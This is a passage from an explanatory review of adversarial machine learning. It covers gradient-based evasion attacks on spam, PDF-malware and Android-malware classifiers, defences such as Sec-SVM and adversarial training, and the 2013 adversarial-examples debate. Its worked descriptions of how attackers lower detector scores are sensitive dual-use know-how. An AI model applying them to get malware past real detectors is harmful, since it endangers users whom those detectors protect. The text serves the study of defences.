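2. Calculate the gradient at the current point and scale it to length one.
3. Move a fixed distance t in the opposite direction.
4. If the new point is further than d_max from x⁰, move it back to the edge of the allowed region. This is the projection step.
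5. Stop when a step barely improves the score. Otherwise return to step 2.

In the toy example, the slope at x = 1 is −0.81, so the attacker raises x. With steps of 0.5 and a budget of 1.5, x moves from 1 to 1.5, 2 and then 2.5. The next step would take x to 3, exceeding the budget, so the projection returns it to 2.5 and the attack stops.

Many features, such as word counts, take only whole-number values, so the attacker cannot always follow the gradient exactly. Instead, the attacker chooses a feasible neighbouring sample that lowers the score and whose direction is as close as possible to the negative gradient.

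Gradient descent may not find the lowest score, because a nonlinear discriminant function can have several local minima and the descent may end in a shallow one. Šrndić and Laskov had given this as the reason evading an RBF classifier is fundamentally harder than evading a linear one. But an attacker only needs a point that scores below the threshold, even if it isn't the lowest.

### The density term

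Sometimes the descent levels off while the score is still above the threshold. Suppose the attacker in the toy example starts at x = −1. The slope there is +0.74 because the score rises towards the malicious training sample at 0, so the descent moves the attack sample to the left. The legitimate sample at 3 is too far away to have any effect. As the attacker keeps lowering x, the score falls towards 0.1 but never reaches zero. The attack sample ends up far from all the training data, and the classifier still labels it as malicious.

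The attacker's success depends on the shape of the boundary, as Biggio and colleagues illustrate with two artificial classifiers. If the boundary encloses the malicious class, the classifier treats everything outside as legitimate, and the attacker can evade it by crossing the boundary in any direction. If the boundary encloses the legitimate class, the classifier treats empty space as malicious, and many gradient descents end there.

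Training does little to constrain a classifier's score in regions without data, so an attacker's surrogate classifier can differ widely from the real one there. The attacker therefore has little reason to trust a low surrogate score in such a region, because the sample may still be detected by the real classifier.

Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards closeness to known legitimate samples:

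F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) · Σ k((x − x_i)/h)

The sum runs over the n legitimate samples available to the attacker and estimates how densely legitimate data fill the area around x, using a kernel k that decreases with distance. The bandwidth h sets how far each sample's influence reaches, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. The attacker now minimises F instead of g. The researchers call the added term the mimicry component because it makes the attack sample resemble legitimate samples in general, whereas Šrndić and Laskov's copying attack imitated a single file.

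In the toy example, let k be exp(−|x − 3|/h), with h = 4 and λ = 10. The slope at −1 changes from +0.74 to −0.18, so the attacker now moves right. Before the sample reaches the legitimate side, it passes through 0, where the classifier's own score rises to 1.10.

With the density term, the attack no longer takes the quickest path to lower g, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score. With a tight budget, an attack that would have succeeded without the term can fail. However, the term also reduces the number of attacks that get stuck.

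In the 2022 slides, Biggio describes a simpler solution from a later paper, which is to start the descent at a point that belongs to the legitimate class. The attacker then does not have to estimate densities.

### A 3 that passes for a 7

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on handwritten digits, where readers can see its effect. They trained a linear SVM to tell 3s from 7s using 100 images from MNIST, a standard collection. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, giving 784 features. The attacker had perfect knowledge and could change the pixels' grey levels, which range from 0 to 255, by up to 5,000 in total. That is enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white, or to change every pixel by about 6 levels.

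The attack changed the total by 10 levels per step for 500 steps. Without the density term, the score fell quickly and the classifier misclassified the 3 as a 7, although the altered image only weakly resembled a 7. With λ set to 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

The first result shows that an attacker can fool this classifier by making the image sufficiently unlike the 3s in the training data, even if it is not a convincing 7. Gradient descent worked here without the density term.

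The 2013 paper states that the SVM in the digit test was linear, but Biggio and Roli later described the resulting images as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms, and the 2022 slides give the kernel as RBF. As published, the digit test illustrates the method but is not evidence about nonlinear classifiers, which comes from the second experiment.

### The test on PDF files

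For the second experiment, Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious PDF files from a public archive and 500 legitimate ones from the web. They randomly split the files into 500 for training and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over five splits. Each feature is the number of times one of about 100 keywords occurs in a file, capped at 100. Removing content could damage a file, so the simulated attacker could only increase these counts. The attack strength was the total number of added keywords, from 0 to 50.

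They compared linear SVMs, SVMs with the RBF kernel, and neural networks with one hidden layer of 5 or 20 units. For each classifier, they set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, and plotted the share of malicious files it missed. With roughly 250 legitimate files in each test set, 0.5% is only about one file, so the exact position of each curve is uncertain.

The curves for an attacker with perfect knowledge show large differences between the classifiers:

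| Classifier | Descent without the density term | Effect of adding the term |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Succeeds almost always with 5 to 10 added keywords | Attack succeeds less often |
| SVM with RBF kernel | Succeeds in a similar way, but needs more additions | With γ = 1, attack succeeds significantly more often |
| Neural network | Stops early for most files | Attack succeeds much more often |

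The linear SVM was easy to evade because its gradient is constant. The attack raised the count of the most useful keyword until it reached the cap, then moved on to the next. The RBF kernel was somewhat harder to evade, as Šrndić and Laskov had claimed, but still far from immune.

The neural networks at first appeared much more robust than either kind of SVM. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to flat regions in the discriminant function. The formula for the network's slope contains the factor g(1 − g), where g is the network's output. This factor is 0.25 at the threshold of 0.5 but only about 0.001 when the network gives a file a 99.9% probability of being malicious. Steps in such a region hardly improve the score, so the attack stops. The density term adds a slope in these flat regions, which allowed the attacker to evade the networks too.

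A designer who had tried only the plain attack would have concluded that neural networks were the safe choice. People had trusted the RBF classifier for much the same reason. In both cases, the attack failed because it was weak.

### Attacks that transfer from a surrogate

Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment for the surrogate-data case, in which the attacker lacks only the training data and the trained parameters. The attacker labelled 100 files by querying the real classifier, then trained a surrogate on them. The real classifier had been trained on five times as many files. The researchers trained five surrogates for each real classifier and averaged the results.

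Without the density term, the attack succeeded only slightly less often than with perfect knowledge. Using the true labels instead of the real classifier's labels gave similar results. Biggio and Roli call this the first experiment to show that adversarial examples transfer from one classifier to another. Keeping the training data and parameters secret therefore offered little protection.

However, the conditions favoured the attacker. The surrogate was the same type of classifier as the target, used the same features, and was trained on 100 files from the same collection. The attack also altered lists of keyword counts rather than the files themselves. Biggio and colleagues thought it would be straightforward to alter a real file to match, but they expected this step to be hard for other kinds of features.

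### An attack on a deployed detector

A year later, *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) tested the attack under harder conditions. The target was PDFrate, an online research service that scores how likely each submitted PDF file is to be malicious. PDFrate uses a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and the score is the share of trees that vote "malicious".

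PDFrate had 202 features, and its designers had publicly described 135 of them. Šrndić and Laskov could alter 68 of them, though they could only increase 33 of those. They built real files and checked that each was still malicious after the changes. This was harder than altering feature lists, because many features depend on one another. In one example, gradient descent produced a negative file size, so they had to settle for a file whose features were close to the intended ones.

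A random forest has no gradient because its score changes in jumps. The researchers therefore ran the gradient attack, including the density term, on an RBF SVM as a surrogate. They also tried a copying attack, which imitated 30 legitimate files in turn and kept the version that scored best on a local classifier. They started from 100 malicious files that PDFrate had seen in training, which made evasion harder.

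Before the attacks, all but three of the 100 files scored 100%. Afterwards the median score was between 29% and 34% for the gradient attack, and between 28% and 42% for copying, depending on what the attacker knew. PDFrate had no official threshold, but if a user had flagged every file scoring above 50%, at least three-quarters of the altered files would have passed in every setting except when the attacker copied files and knew only the features.

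Extra knowledge lowered the score surprisingly little. An attacker who knew only some of the features could reduce the median to about 33%, and one who also had the training data and the exact algorithm could reduce it to about 28%. Having the training data made the result easier to predict, however. A random forest that the researchers trained on other data gave the altered files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. When the researchers used PDFrate's own training data, the two medians were 29% and 28%.

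The scores on the surrogate are better evidence on the question of nonlinearity than those on PDFrate. The surrogate was an RBF SVM, a type of classifier that Šrndić and Laskov had described in 2013 as almost immune. The gradient attack pushed all 100 files far across its boundary. This result is weaker in the setting where the surrogate had trained on other data, because it had mislabelled more than a quarter of the files before the attack. When it had trained on PDFrate's data, it labelled all 100 correctly before the attack and none correctly afterwards. Šrndić and Laskov thought it very likely that the attack would have achieved perfect evasion if PDFrate had used this SVM.

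The attack worked less well on the random forest, which is also nonlinear. This could mean that random forests are harder to evade, or only that an SVM is an imperfect stand-in for one. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the researchers could not run the gradient attack on the forest directly.

The 2014 paper contradicts the 2013 result but does not mention it. Šrndić's thesis explicitly corrected the result three years later, counting the repeated copying experiment as evidence against the detector's robustness.

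By then Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) had evaded the 2013 detector without using gradients. Their program, described in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, randomly changes a malicious file and searches for a variant that the classifier accepts but that still behaves maliciously. According to Šrndić, it succeeded for all 500 starting files within two days on one computer. Šrndić finds the result plausible but probably too optimistic. The 500 files targeted only two vulnerabilities, and before any attack the detector had recognised only 502 of the 1,384 candidates. Šrndić suspects that the team processed the features differently from those in the detector's training data, which would have weakened the detector before the attack began.

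## Defences designed against simulated attacks

In the last step of the proactive arms race, the designer revises a classifier that did badly against a simulated attack. Most defences from the Cagliari group and its contemporaries aim to increase the number of changes an attacker must make to evade the classifier, rather than to make evasion impossible.

### Spreading the weight over more words

Spammers attack a linear filter by first changing the words with the largest weights. Kolcz and Teo (2009) and Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) therefore tried to train filters in which no word has a much larger weight than the rest.

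For example, two spam filters might have the same three-word vocabulary and a bias of −1.5. One has weights of 5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the other has a weight of 2 on each word. Both receive a spam email that contains all three words.

| Words removed | Score with weights 5, 0.5, 0.5 | Score with weights 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

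Both filters give the original email the same score, but the spammer has to remove only one word to get past the first and all three to get past the second.

The 2010 method trains many linear filters, each on a random sample of the emails and a random subset of the words, and averages them. A filter trained without the word "prize" has to use other words, so averaging spreads the weight over more words. The average of several linear filters is itself a linear filter, so labelling an email takes no longer than with a single filter.

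Both groups used a measure called weight evenness. For d words it is

E = 2/(d − 1) · [d − (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_d)]

where s_k is the share of the total absolute weight that the k heaviest words hold. E is 1 if all the weights are equal in size and 0 if one word holds everything. The first filter above has an evenness of 0.25 and the second has 1.

Evenness is quick to calculate because it requires no simulated attack, but it can be misleading. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020, first published in 2016), Zhang, Chan and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers and compared the evenness of each with its "hardness of evasion", the average number of changes an attacker needs. The correlation was almost zero. They suggest this is because evenness does not depend on the data. For example, if the second filter had a bias of −5.5, its evenness would still be 1, but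 the spam email would score only 0.5, and removing any one word would be enough to evade the filter.

### Worst-case noise and the size of the weights

A theoretical argument for even weights came from work on why support vector machines do well on new data. An SVM minimises its loss on the training samples plus a regularisation term, which penalises large weights. The usual explanation is that this penalty stops the classifier from fitting the training data too closely. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that for linear SVMs, training against worst-case noise also produces exactly this kind of penalty.

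The case of one training sample shows why. Let x be its features and y its label, +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The SVM's loss on it is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

where w·x is the weighted sum of the features and b is the bias. The loss is zero only if the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. Now let an attacker subtract noise δ from x, where the size of the noise, ‖δ‖, is at most c. The second term in the loss becomes

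1 − y(w·(x − δ) + b) = 1 − y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ)

The attacker wants y(w·δ) to be as large as possible. The largest value of w·δ for noise of size 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*. With a budget of c, the attacker can therefore add c‖w‖*. (The label y makes no difference, because the attacker can reverse the sign of the noise.) The worst-case loss is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + c‖w‖*)

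If the classifier mislabels the sample even without noise, this equals the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖*, which is a regularisation term.

When there are many samples, Xu and colleagues let the attacker divide one noise budget c among them. Noise on a sample raises its loss by at most the size of that noise times ‖w‖*, so the total loss cannot rise by more than c‖w‖*. They also assume that no linear classifier labels all the training data correctly, so the attacker can always reach this limit by using the whole budget on a sample that the classifier labels wrongly.

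The right penalty depends on how the designer measures noise. If the designer sums the absolute changes to all features, the attacker does best by putting the whole change into the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is the absolute value of that weight. Penalising it pushes the weights towards the same size, which suits defence against an attacker who changes a few features a lot. If the designer uses Euclidean distance, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w, which the standard SVM already penalises. The standard SVM is therefore suited to defence against an attacker who changes many features slightly.

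The theorem covers a weaker attacker than a spammer in one respect. Xu and colleagues chose a shared budget because they considered it overly conservative to let noise hit every sample at once, but a spammer can rewrite every email. Demontis (2018), in *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, a doctoral thesis from Cagliari, gives a bound that applies to each sample separately:

fall in score ≤ largest absolute weight × total change to the features

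In the three-word spam example, if the largest weight is 2, the spammer needs at least three changes to bring the score from 4.5 to below zero. If the largest weight is 5, one change could be enough.

### A more secure Android malware detector

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), Demontis, Melis and colleagues applied this theory to Drebin, a malware detector that runs on Android phones. Drebin inspects an app's code without running it. Each feature is 1 if the app contains a certain item, such as a request for permission to send text messages, and 0 otherwise. A linear SVM then labels the app as malicious or benign.

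Their replacement, Sec-SVM, is the same SVM with an upper and a lower limit on every weight. The researchers simulated attacks on apps held back from training, then chose the limits that gave the best combination of detection without an attack and average detection under attacks of increasing strength.

They used about 121,000 harmless apps and 5,600 malicious ones, and kept the 10,000 most informative features. They compared all classifiers at thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps. Without an attack, an averaged ensemble of the 2010 type did best, detecting over 96% of malware. Sec-SVM did slightly worse than Drebin.

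When the attacker had perfect knowledge, Drebin's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues describe this as about a tenfold improvement, although the ratio is 7.5. The largest weights were about 2.5 in Drebin, 1 in the ensemble and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so the most a single change could shift Sec-SVM's score was about a fifth of the most it could shift Drebin's.

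The protection given by thirteen extra changes depends on how hard they are to make. Adding a feature is often easy, since an app can request a permission it never uses or contain code that never runs. Removing one is riskier, because the attacker has to hide a function call that the malware needs, and Android may close the app after a single mistake. Sec-SVM had larger weights on signs of malware than on signs of harmlessness, so the simulated attacker mostly had to remove features. But the attack changed lists of features, not the apps themselves, so the experiment does not show how many of the apps would still have run after those changes.

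The result also seems to conflict with the near-zero correlation that Zhang and colleagues found. The findings may differ because the weights of their 200 classifiers varied in evenness only by chance, whereas Sec-SVM forces the weights to be much more even than ordinary training does.

To see what happens without a targeted attack, the researchers also disguised real malware with DexGuard, a commercial tool that protects apps against copying. No classifier's detection rate fell below 90%, so a test with this tool alone would not have revealed Drebin's weakness.

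Demontis and colleagues concede that Sec-SVM's performance against well-informed attackers may still be unsatisfactory. They suggest retraining often and varying how the training data are collected so that attackers learn less about the system, which would make the protection depend partly on obscurity.

Even weights also use more memory and computation, because nearly every feature gets a weight. For devices with limited hardware, Demontis proposes the penalty

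(1 − ρ) · (sum of the absolute weights) + ρ · (largest absolute weight)

The first part pushes many weights to zero, and the second makes the remaining weights more equal. A designer who raises ρ gives up some sparsity for more security.

### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Designers often discard features to save computation, and the usual methods keep whichever features give the best accuracy on collected data. That can produce a filter that a single misspelling defeats, like the earlier one that relied only on "prize".

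Zhang and colleagues add security to the criterion. They look for the set of features that maximises

accuracy + λ · hardness of evasion

where λ sets how much security counts. One version of the method starts with no features. At each step it tries adding every remaining feature in turn, trains a classifier on each candidate set, and simulates attacks to find how many changes evasion takes. It then keeps the feature with the best total.

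The spam test used features chosen from a list of 500 words and a linear SVM trained on 2,500 emails. The new method and the traditional one did not differ significantly without an attack, but the new method was always significantly better under attack. Even so, an attacker who knew which words the filter used and changed up to 20 words could evade it almost every time, even when using a surrogate classifier trained on only 500 emails.

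The results for malicious PDF files were less clear. The average detection rate under attack was higher, but it varied so much between runs that few of the differences were significant when the attacker had perfect knowledge. Still, the method's choice of features makes sense. It favoured keywords that are more common in malicious files, and an attacker who can only add keywords cannot lower those counts to imitate a legitimate file.

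The main drawback is the amount of computation. Choosing 100 of 500 words one at a time means comparing 45,050 candidate sets, and Zhang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, so each set requires at least five rounds of training as well as the simulated attacks. They point out that designers usually select features before deployment, when speed matters less. As a shortcut when attackers can only add content, the researchers also suggest preferring features with low values in legitimate samples.

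### Drawing the filter at random

In 2008, Biggio, Fumera and Roli used an ensemble of classifiers to randomise the decision boundary. This is a form of security by obscurity, because an attacker who sends test emails gets only imperfect feedback.

Whether picking a filter at random is better than averaging the filters depends on the attacker. For example, three filters could each have a bias of −1.5, with weights of (5, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 5). If the system picks one at random for each email, a three-word spam gets through a third of the time with one word removed and two-thirds of the time with two removed. If the system averages the filters, every weight is 2 and neither version gets through.

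A spammer who sends a million emails would be content if a third of them got through, so averaging is the better choice in this example. Random drawing makes more sense where each failure does the attacker serious harm, or where the attacker can make only a few queries. In 2018, Biggio and Roli still considered it an open question whether randomisation makes a good surrogate harder to train.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

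A classifier normally has to choose one of its labels even for an input unlike anything in its training data. Attackers can exploit the regions of input space that contain no training data, which researchers call blind spots. One defence is to let the classifier reject inputs from these regions and ask a person.

Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, tested this on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects that a human teacher shows it. A deep neural network, already trained on a large collection of photographs, turns each image into 4,096 features. A simpler classifier then scores each known object and picks the one with the highest score. When the teacher corrects a mistake, the robot retrains only the classifier because it lacks the computing power to retrain the network.

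In the protected version, the last part consists of SVMs with the RBF kernel, and the robot accepts the highest-scoring class only if its score is above zero. When an image is far from all the training images, its similarities to them are close to zero, so each score is close to the SVM's bias. If the biases are negative, the robot rejects the image.

The researchers attacked the system with the maximum-confidence method, using up to 28 objects such as cups and detergent bottles. In most cases, accuracy fell more slowly with rejection than without it. Accuracy with rejection rose for small changes to the images, probably because slightly altered images fell in blind spots, where the robot could recognise them as attacks.

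With a larger budget, the attack moved the images out of the blind spots and among the training images of another object. Rejection then stopped helping, although a person would still have recognised the original object. According to Biggio and Roli, the changes became barely visible only at a Euclidean distance of about 150 to 200. A distance of 200, spread evenly over the 49,152 colour values in an image, changes each value by less than 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

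The weakness lay in the deep network. Melis and colleagues altered images by a distance of 10, both in random directions and in the direction the attack would choose. The random changes moved the 4,096 features by 0.022 on average, while the attack moved them by 2.386, more than 100 times as far. Because the network amplifies the attacker's changes, replacing the classifier that follows it can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Melis and colleagues recommend retraining the network so that similar images produce similar features.

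### Identical features

No classifier can tell an attack sample from a legitimate one with exactly the same features, because it gives both the same label. Barreno and colleagues describe one such pair of emails, the "watch" messages.

The same reasoning applies to whole collections of apps. If an attacker alters malware until every combination of features is as common among malicious apps as among harmless ones, a classifier that relies on those features will flag the same share of both groups, whichever algorithm trained it. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps, it will catch only 1% of the malware.

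Demontis and colleagues simulated a mimicry attack on Drebin. The attacker knew the features Drebin used but not its algorithm, and gave malicious apps the features that were more common in harmless ones. This worked less well than the perfect-knowledge attack when the attacker could make only a few changes. After many changes, however, the malicious apps' features were distributed almost like those of harmless apps.

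The designer then needs different features, preferably ones that are hard for attackers to change. To test this, the researchers trained a version of Sec-SVM only on the app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions. An attacker can add entries to this file but cannot safely remove those the malware needs. When there was no attack, this version detected significantly less malware than the others, so the features that were harder to manipulate were also less informative.

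### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A defence can reduce accuracy on unaltered data because it prevents the classifier from fully using its best evidence. In the three-word spam example, suppose the first word occurs only in spam, while the other two also occur together in some legitimate emails. The uneven filter gives such an email a score of 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5 and delivers it, while the even filter gives it a score of 2 + 2 − 1.5 = 2.5 and blocks it.

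The designer can correct this by changing the even filter's bias to −4.5, which lowers the legitimate email's score to −0.5. But the spam email then scores 1.5, and the spammer needs to remove only one word, as with the uneven filter. Even weights work well only if the classifier has several reliable signs of an attack to spread the weight over. Drebin, with its 10,000 features, probably had many such signs, which would explain why Sec-SVM lost so little accuracy.

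The designer sets the trade-off between security and accuracy by choosing the rejection threshold. Melis and colleagues tried a stricter threshold that made each SVM miss 5% more images of its own object. Security improved significantly, but the robot made more mistakes on unaltered images.

The designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up, since the simulation only shows how much each choice would lower it. Zhang and colleagues accepted a fall of at most one point in the detection rate measured without an attack, then looked for the most secure setting within that limit. This is sensible when attacks are rare or the designer is unsure how attackers will behave. Where nearly every malicious input comes from someone trying to evade the classifier, as in spam filtering, a larger fall may be worthwhile.

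### Retraining on simulated attacks

The most direct defence is to add simulated attacks to the training data with their correct labels. Dalvi and colleagues proposed this for spam filters in 2004. The designer finds the best attack on the current filter, retrains on the altered emails, and repeats both steps because the new filter has a different best attack.

Biggio and Roli consider this "not very different" from adversarial training, which researchers later used to protect deep networks. In its standard form, adversarial training looks for the weights w that minimise

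sum over the training samples of [largest loss that noise of size at most ε can cause]

This is close to the problem that Xu and colleagues solved, but each sample has its own limit on noise, and there is no simple formula for the worst noise when the classifier is a deep network. The training program therefore has to search for it with a gradient attack, much like the one Biggio and colleagues used in 2013. If the attack takes ten steps, each round of training requires roughly eleven times as many gradient calculations as usual.

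Retraining on simulated attacks works partly by closing blind spots, as the classifier learns to treat the altered samples as malicious and draws a tighter boundary around the legitimate ones. The tighter boundary can also make it mislabel more legitimate inputs. Biggio and Roli describe this retraining as heuristic, with no formal guarantee that it converges or that the resulting classifier is robust. A network may also do well only against the attack used in training.

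Adversarial training remains one of the main defences against evasion. In its 2025 guidance, NIST lists it among the most promising mitigations but warns that it requires a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data. The designer also has to choose ε before training. The image-classifier rankings that Scionis and colleagues examined in 2026 changed considerably with attack strength, so a network trained at one value of ε needs testing at others.

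## Whether adversarial examples were discovered or rediscovered in 2013

Deep networks entered this research in December 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make accurate image classifiers fail with changes to a picture that a person would hardly notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and many later papers date research on attacks against machine learning from this result. Biggio and Roli object that spam researchers had been fooling classifiers since 2004, and that the Cagliari and Tübingen team had published its gradient attack on neural networks three months before Szegedy's paper.

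### What Szegedy and colleagues found

The seven researchers, most of them at Google or New York University, wanted to understand what deep networks learn, not to test security. Part of their paper is about interpreting single units in a network. Other researchers had tried to do this by collecting the images that activate a unit most strongly. Szegedy and colleagues found that images chosen the same way for a random mixture of units look just as coherent.

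The rest of the paper concerns stability. A photograph of a bus still shows a bus after changes of a few grey levels, so a network that recognises buses should give it the same label. The team searched for the smallest changes that do alter a label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected these changes to affect the background or the object's shape, but they were almost invisible.

For an image x and a wrong label l chosen in advance, the problem is to find the change r that

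minimises ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r staying between 0 and 1

Here f(x) is the network's label and ‖r‖ is the Euclidean length of the change. An exact solution is hard to compute, so the researchers minimised a combined penalty instead:

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the network is confident in the wrong label l. Raising c favours a smaller change but makes the network less likely to assign that label. The researchers searched for a value of c that gave a small change and still produced the label, running L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation method, for each value. Because a network's loss can have many local minima, the method may miss an even smaller change.

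They tried this on three collections of images:

- **MNIST**, the handwritten digits, with linear classifiers and small neural networks
- **ImageNet**, a large set of labelled photographs, with the deep network AlexNet
- **about 10 million images from YouTube**, with a network of about a billion parameters, to which they added a classifier that recognises cars.

They measured the size of a change as the root mean square difference over the n pixels:

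distortion = √(Σ(x′_i − x_i)² / n)

The average distortion needed to make AlexNet misclassify 64 randomly chosen images was 0.0065, or less than 2 levels per pixel on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The paper shows several of the distorted images, all of which AlexNet labels as ostriches, next to the originals and the differences magnified ten times.

Digits needed larger changes. An average distortion of 0.058, or about 15 levels, was enough to make a network with two hidden layers of 100 units mislabel every training image. Random noise was far less effective. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

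Szegedy and colleagues report that they always found an adversarial example, for every network and every image they tried.

### Transfer between networks

The team also tested whether adversarial examples made for one network fool another. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained three small networks. Networks A and B learned from the same half but had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the other half. They then made adversarial examples for A and tested them on B and C.

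| Change to the test digits | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (average distortion 0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same direction, distortion increased to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Network C mislabelled 2.1% of the unaltered test digits, so the smallest changes added less than four percentage points to its error rate. Most of the evidence for transfer between training sets comes from the larger changes, which move the digits well past network A's decision boundary. All the transfer figures are for small networks tested on digits, and the paper gives none for AlexNet.

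### Spam filters in 2004 and 2005

*Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) at the University of Washington, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter used naive Bayes, which is a linear classifier because it adds up a weight for each word in a message. Each weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail.

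The spammer pays a cost for each change to an email and earns a fixed amount if the email gets through. The best response is the cheapest set of changes that makes the filter label the email as legitimate, which Dalvi and colleagues call the "minimum cost camouflage". If this costs more than the spammer would earn, the spammer leaves the email as it is.

They tested the attack on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. Without an attack, the filter missed 94 spam messages at its strictest setting. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408.

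Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each email that looks harmless, it finds the spam messages that the spammer would have disguised as that email and adds up their probabilities. This filter missed 93 messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. It had the advantage of being given the spammer's exact costs.

The researchers also let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other. Once the filter had learned to treat the words the spammer was adding as signs of spam, the spammer stopped using them. The filter then stopped treating them as signs of spam, and they became useful again. Performance kept alternating between two values.

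In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that a spammer knows the filter perfectly. The spammer in their model knows none of the filter's weights but can send test messages to an account that it protects. The spammer starts with the spam they want to send and a legitimate message that the filter delivers. They treat the legitimate message as a heavily altered version of the spam and undo the alterations one at a time, keeping each reversal only if the filter still delivers the result. The spammer then looks for any two alterations that a single new one can replace, and repeats both steps until neither works. Lowd and Meek proved that the final message needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

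Lowd and Meek attacked two linear filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy (also called logistic regression), trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. Depending on the list of words available to the spammer, the median attack changed 23 to 34 words against naive Bayes, but only 10 to 12 against maximum entropy. They attribute the difference to the maximum entropy filter having more large weights. Later defences tried to remove this weakness by spreading the weight more evenly.

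In over half the runs, the attack needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible. The median number of test messages it needed ranged from 9,000 to 261,000. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, the spammer could not get started because swapping words between the two messages never revealed a useful word.

Both papers look for the smallest change to an input that changes a classifier's decision. On a poster about the work, Lowd and Meek say the spammer's goal is to "minimally modify a spam message". Szegedy and colleagues posed the same kind of problem for images eight years later, measuring the change by Euclidean distance instead of the number of words changed.

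### Two objectives on the same classifier

The 2013 evasion attack from Cagliari and Tübingen has a different objective, which is to lower the score as far as a fixed budget allows. The difference is easy to see on a linear classifier with two features:

g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 − 2

As before, a sample is legitimate if g is below zero. A malicious sample at (1, 1) scores 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. The gradient is (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the score falls by 5 for each unit of distance the attacker moves in the opposite direction.

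| Distance moved | New position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 5 |
| 0.5 | (0.7, 0.6) | 2.5 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0 |
| 1.5 | (0.1, −0.2) | −2.5 |

The score falls to 0 at distance 1. A minimum-distance attack stops just beyond that point, because a score of exactly 0 still counts as malicious. A maximum-confidence attack with a budget of 1.5 continues to a score of −2.5.

If the designer lowers the threshold by 1, the classifier flags every sample that scores −1 or more, so it catches the first attack but not the second. To catch the second, the designer would have to lower the threshold to −2.5, which would probably make the classifier flag more legitimate samples.

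The extra distance also helps an attacker who has the weights slightly wrong. Suppose the attacker's surrogate classifier is 4x_1 + 3x_2 − 2, with the two weights swapped. Like the real classifier, it gives the sample a score of 5 and puts the boundary at distance 1. But an attacker who moves that far straight toward the surrogate's boundary reaches (0.2, 0.4), where the real score is 0.2, and the classifier still detects the sample. Using the full budget of 1.5 in the same direction, the attacker reaches (−0.2, 0.1), where the real score is −2.2.

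The digit experiment by Szegedy and colleagues shows the same effect in real networks. The smallest changes that fooled network A rarely fooled network C, but larger changes in the same direction did so 43% of the time.

### Minimal changes as a misconception

Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about evasion attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They expect real attackers to use all the perturbation available to them. As support, they cite Carlini and Wagner, who used high-confidence attacks to break defences designed against minimally perturbed examples.

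They also argue that a designer can learn only about an average level of change from minimal examples, not about the worst case. Suppose the smallest changes that fool a classifier on four inputs have sizes 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.4. An attacker limited to changes of size 0.5 would succeed on three of the four inputs, although the average of 1 might suggest that such an attacker would usually fail.

This argument is a reason not to report the average, but it isn't an objection to the attack itself. A designer who keeps all four numbers can draw a security evaluation curve from them, since an input that needs a change of 0.2 is also vulnerable at every larger budget. Maximum-confidence attacks are more informative only when the attacker has to rely on a surrogate or the designer may move the threshold, but both situations are common.

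The smallest change that makes a network mislabel an image is the natural measure for studying instability, because it measures how far the image can be altered before the network's output becomes wrong. A large change would be ambiguous, since the network should change its label if someone alters a picture of a 3 until it looks like a 7.

Szegedy and colleagues also studied instability in AlexNet by calculating the most that each layer with weights can enlarge a difference between two inputs. These limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product across all eight layers is nearly 800,000, leaving aside the network's normalisation steps. The network's true maximum may be much lower, because no single difference has to reach the limit in every layer. A small overall limit would have ruled out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

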